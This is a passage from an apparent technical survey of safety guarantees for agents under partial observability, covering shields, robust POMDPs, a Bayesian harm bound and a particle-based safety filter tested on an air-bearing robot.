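| Shield | Failed | Stuck | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal, 99.5% confidence | 12.5% | 85.5% | 2% |
| Conformal, 95% confidence | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| Interval, β = 0.90 | 32% | 46% | 22% |
| Single belief, β = 0.95 | 47% | 15% | 38% |

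The high failure rate at 95% confidence is expected. If each set independently has a 5% chance of missing the true state, the chance of at least one miss in 20 steps is 64%. At 99.5% confidence, that chance falls to 10%, but the sets are then so large that the states in them seldom share a safe action. A belief can do better because it combines earlier readings with the latest one.

### One policy for a whole set of models

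In a robust POMDP, the designer looks for a complete policy, rather than a shield, that meets the specification for every model in a given set. It is as if an opponent picks the probabilities after seeing the policy. *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (2024) distinguishes static uncertainty, where the opponent chooses once, from dynamic uncertainty, where the opponent may choose again at every step. The beliefs of 0.2 and 0.127 in the earlier example come from these two assumptions.

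*Solving Robust POMDPs with Omega-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Latha, Reji and colleagues, 2026) proves that robust POMDPs with dynamic uncertainty are equivalent to games between two players with limited information. The result requires that the opponent can choose the probabilities for each state and action separately, from a set with finitely many corners, such as one defined by intervals. After the agent acts, the opponent picks a corner, and it can produce any distribution in the set by picking corners at random.

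Known results about games then carry over. Deciding whether some policy avoids bad states with probability 1 is EXPTIME-complete. Whether some policy avoids them with at least a given probability is undecidable, as it is for ordinary POMDPs. Deciding whether some policy reaches a goal with probability 1 is EXPTIME-complete if the opponent sees the true state, and an open problem if it doesn't.

For almost-sure avoidance, a designer can simply list every transition that some model in the set allows. For thresholds, *Pessimistic Iterative Planning with RNNs for Robust POMDPs* (2024) notes that exact robust planning over beliefs works only for small state spaces. Its alternative is to repeatedly pick a pessimistic model from the intervals and look for a finite-state controller that performs well on that model.

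Sometimes the uncertainty is between a few distinct models, for example when experts disagree. Bovy, Suilen and Probine (2025), in *Multi-Environment POMDPs*, look for the policy with the best worst-case reward across these models. They show that making the choice of model part of the hidden state gives a single POMDP with an unknown starting belief. For instance, a robot whose sensor may be good or worn starts with an unknown probability that the sensor is worn.

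Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, calculate how wrong the sensor model can be before an existing finite-state controller becomes unacceptable. They allow every observation probability to deviate from its assumed value by up to δ and compute the controller's worst-case value. That value cannot improve as δ grows, so they can find the largest acceptable δ by binary search.

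The two-cell robot that steps after silence has a risk of 0.18m, where m is the sensor's miss rate. It meets a risk limit of 0.02 if m is at most 0.111, slightly above the assumed 0.1, and a limit of 0.05 if m is at most 0.278. The designer can use these thresholds to decide how precisely to measure the miss rate, and therefore how many tests to run.

The calculation is easier when the error rates may change with the history. Kraske and colleagues prove that the rates then need to depend only on the controller's memory node, which gives a polynomial-time algorithm. If the rates are unknown but fixed, the algorithm may need exponential time. The implementations handle problems with tens of thousands of states, but they approximate the values, while the proofs of correctness assume exact values.

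### Bounding harm when the true model is unknown

Intervals require labelled readings from every state. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) require less in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, which studies how to bound the probability that an action causes harm when nobody knows which of many theories about the world is true. The paper is about advanced AI systems, but a theory can also be a model of a robot's sensors and surroundings.

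Their method gives each theory a probability, updates it by Bayes' rule and ranks the theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least c times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. The bound is the highest probability of harm that any remaining theory predicts.

Suppose three theories have probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and predict that a step is fatal with probability 0.01, 0.08 and 0.60. The weighted average is 0.057. With c = 0.1, the method drops the third theory and the bound is 0.08. With c = 0.04, it keeps all three and the bound is 0.60.

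Bengio and colleagues prove that if c is smaller than δ times the true theory's initial probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ the bound holds for every action at every step. The true theory must therefore be on the list from the start. If the data are independent samples from a fixed distribution, the bound eventually needs only one theory, the one with the highest product of probability and predicted harm. The proof doesn't establish how much data this takes, and an agent that changes its behaviour as it learns doesn't produce samples of this kind.

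They tested the method on a gambling problem with ten options, in which any reward above a certain level kills the agent. There are 1,024 equally likely theories about the rewards, so a guarantee with δ = 0.05 needs c below 0.00005. The safeguard rejected almost every action when c was close to zero, and the agent often died when c was close to one. For values in between, the results resembled those of the plain weighted average, which has no guarantee.

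Bengio and colleagues also tried a safeguard that used the true theory and allowed any action with a risk of up to 0.1, and many agents still died. An agent that takes a 0.1 risk of death at every step has a 93 percent chance of dying within 25 steps.

### A safety filter on a floating robot

Unlike the work described so far in this section, Vahs and colleagues use a physical robot, which they run with three controllers combined. The first is a simple controller that steers the average estimated position towards the goal. The second, learned in simulation, steers the robot to places where its sensors reduce the uncertainty. The third is a safety filter that changes the resulting command as little as possible to keep the robot out of the unsafe area.

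The filter represents the belief by particles, each a possible position of the robot. It ignores the fraction δ of particles that have come closest to the unsafe area or entered it, and keeps the rest out of that area. With 8,000 particles and δ = 0.01, it keeps 7,921 out. Vahs and colleagues prove that the robot then stays safe with probability at least 1 − δ between two measurements, and at least (1 − δ)ᴹ over a run with M measurements.

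This bound decays like the one for interval shields. A ten-second run with five measurements per second has M = 50, so δ = 0.01 guarantees safety with a probability of only 0.61. In one of their simulated tasks, the robot would not move with δ that small, so they used 0.1, which lowers the guaranteed probability to 0.005. The observed safety rate in that task was between 87 and 97 percent.

A 95 percent guarantee over 50 measurements requires a δ of about 0.001. The formula that Vahs and colleagues print for δ contains a slip and gives 0.058, which would guarantee only 5 percent. The correct formula is δ = 1 − (1 − r)^(1/M), where r is the permitted risk for the whole run and M is the number of measurements.

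The proof also assumes that the particles are independent samples from the true belief, which is only approximately true for any finite number of particles, and that the filter always finds a permissible command. The most doubtful assumption is that a measurement never turns an acceptable belief into an unacceptable one. An informative reading can do this, as the beep does in the two-cell example, though Vahs and colleagues report that they did not observe it in their simulations and experiments. The belief update also uses the assumed error rates of the sensors, so the guarantee does not cover errors in those rates.

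They compared their controller with two planners for constrained POMDPs, CPOMCPOW and CPFT-DPW, in 100 simulated runs per task. In the "lightdark" task, a robot on a line gets its best position readings right next to the unsafe area. In the "antenna" task, a robot on a plane measures only its distance to an antenna. The table gives the share of runs that stayed safe, then the share that also reached the goal.

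| Controller | Lightdark | Antenna |
|---|---|---|
| CPOMCPOW, steps of 1 s | 0.69 / 0.40 | not given |
| CPOMCPOW, steps of 0.1 s | 0.86 / 0.47 | 1.00 / 0 |
| CPFT-DPW, steps of 1 s | 0.35 / 0.35 | not given |
| CPFT-DPW, steps of 0.1 s | 0.79 / 0.56 | 0.99 / 0 |
| Vahs and colleagues, without the safety filter | 0.03 / 0.03 | 0.41 / 0.40 |
| Vahs and colleagues, without information gathering | 1.00 / 0.51 | 0.98 / 0.05 |
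| Vahs and colleagues, complete | 1.00 / 0.99 | 0.98 / 0.95 |

On the antenna task, the constrained planners were just as safe but never reached the goal. On the lightdark task, shorter planning steps made them safer because they could react faster, but they reached the goal less often because they planned less far ahead. Tests with parts of the method removed showed that the filter provides the safety and that the robot usually needs to gather information to reach the goal.

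The comparison somewhat favours the new controller. The planners limit an expected cost, so Vahs and colleagues had to restate the task with distance to the goal as the reward and distance to the unsafe area as the cost. They also kept the planners' published settings but trained a component of their own method for each environment. Even 100 runs without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3 percent.

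The physical robot floats on air bearings over a smooth floor, which imitates weightlessness in two dimensions. It represents a spacecraft whose cameras have failed, so it can find its position only by bumping into walls and detecting the impact. In one layout, it bumped into the top wall after 12 seconds, passed through a narrow corridor, and bumped again to confirm its position before reaching a repair station. In another, it needed one bump when it started on the right and three when it started elsewhere.

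These trials showed, as a simulation can't, that the filter could run 50 times per second with 8,000 particles on a moving machine, and that a controller trained only in simulation could work there without retraining. The real floor also had a hazard that the simulated one lacked, because the bearings got stuck near parts of the border and the robot could use only three of the four walls. Besides impacts, the robot relied on a speed estimate from the laboratory's motion-capture cameras, with noise added.

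The trials are very weak evidence of how often the robot fails. Vahs and colleagues describe three successful runs and give no success rate, and three successes rule out only failure rates above 63 percent. A laboratory like this could produce better evidence about the sensor, since motion capture records where the robot was at each reading. In simulation, the bump sensor gives a wrong reading 1 percent of the time. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the real sensor misses fewer than 1 percent of impacts would take 299 impacts without a miss, and the three runs contain six impacts.
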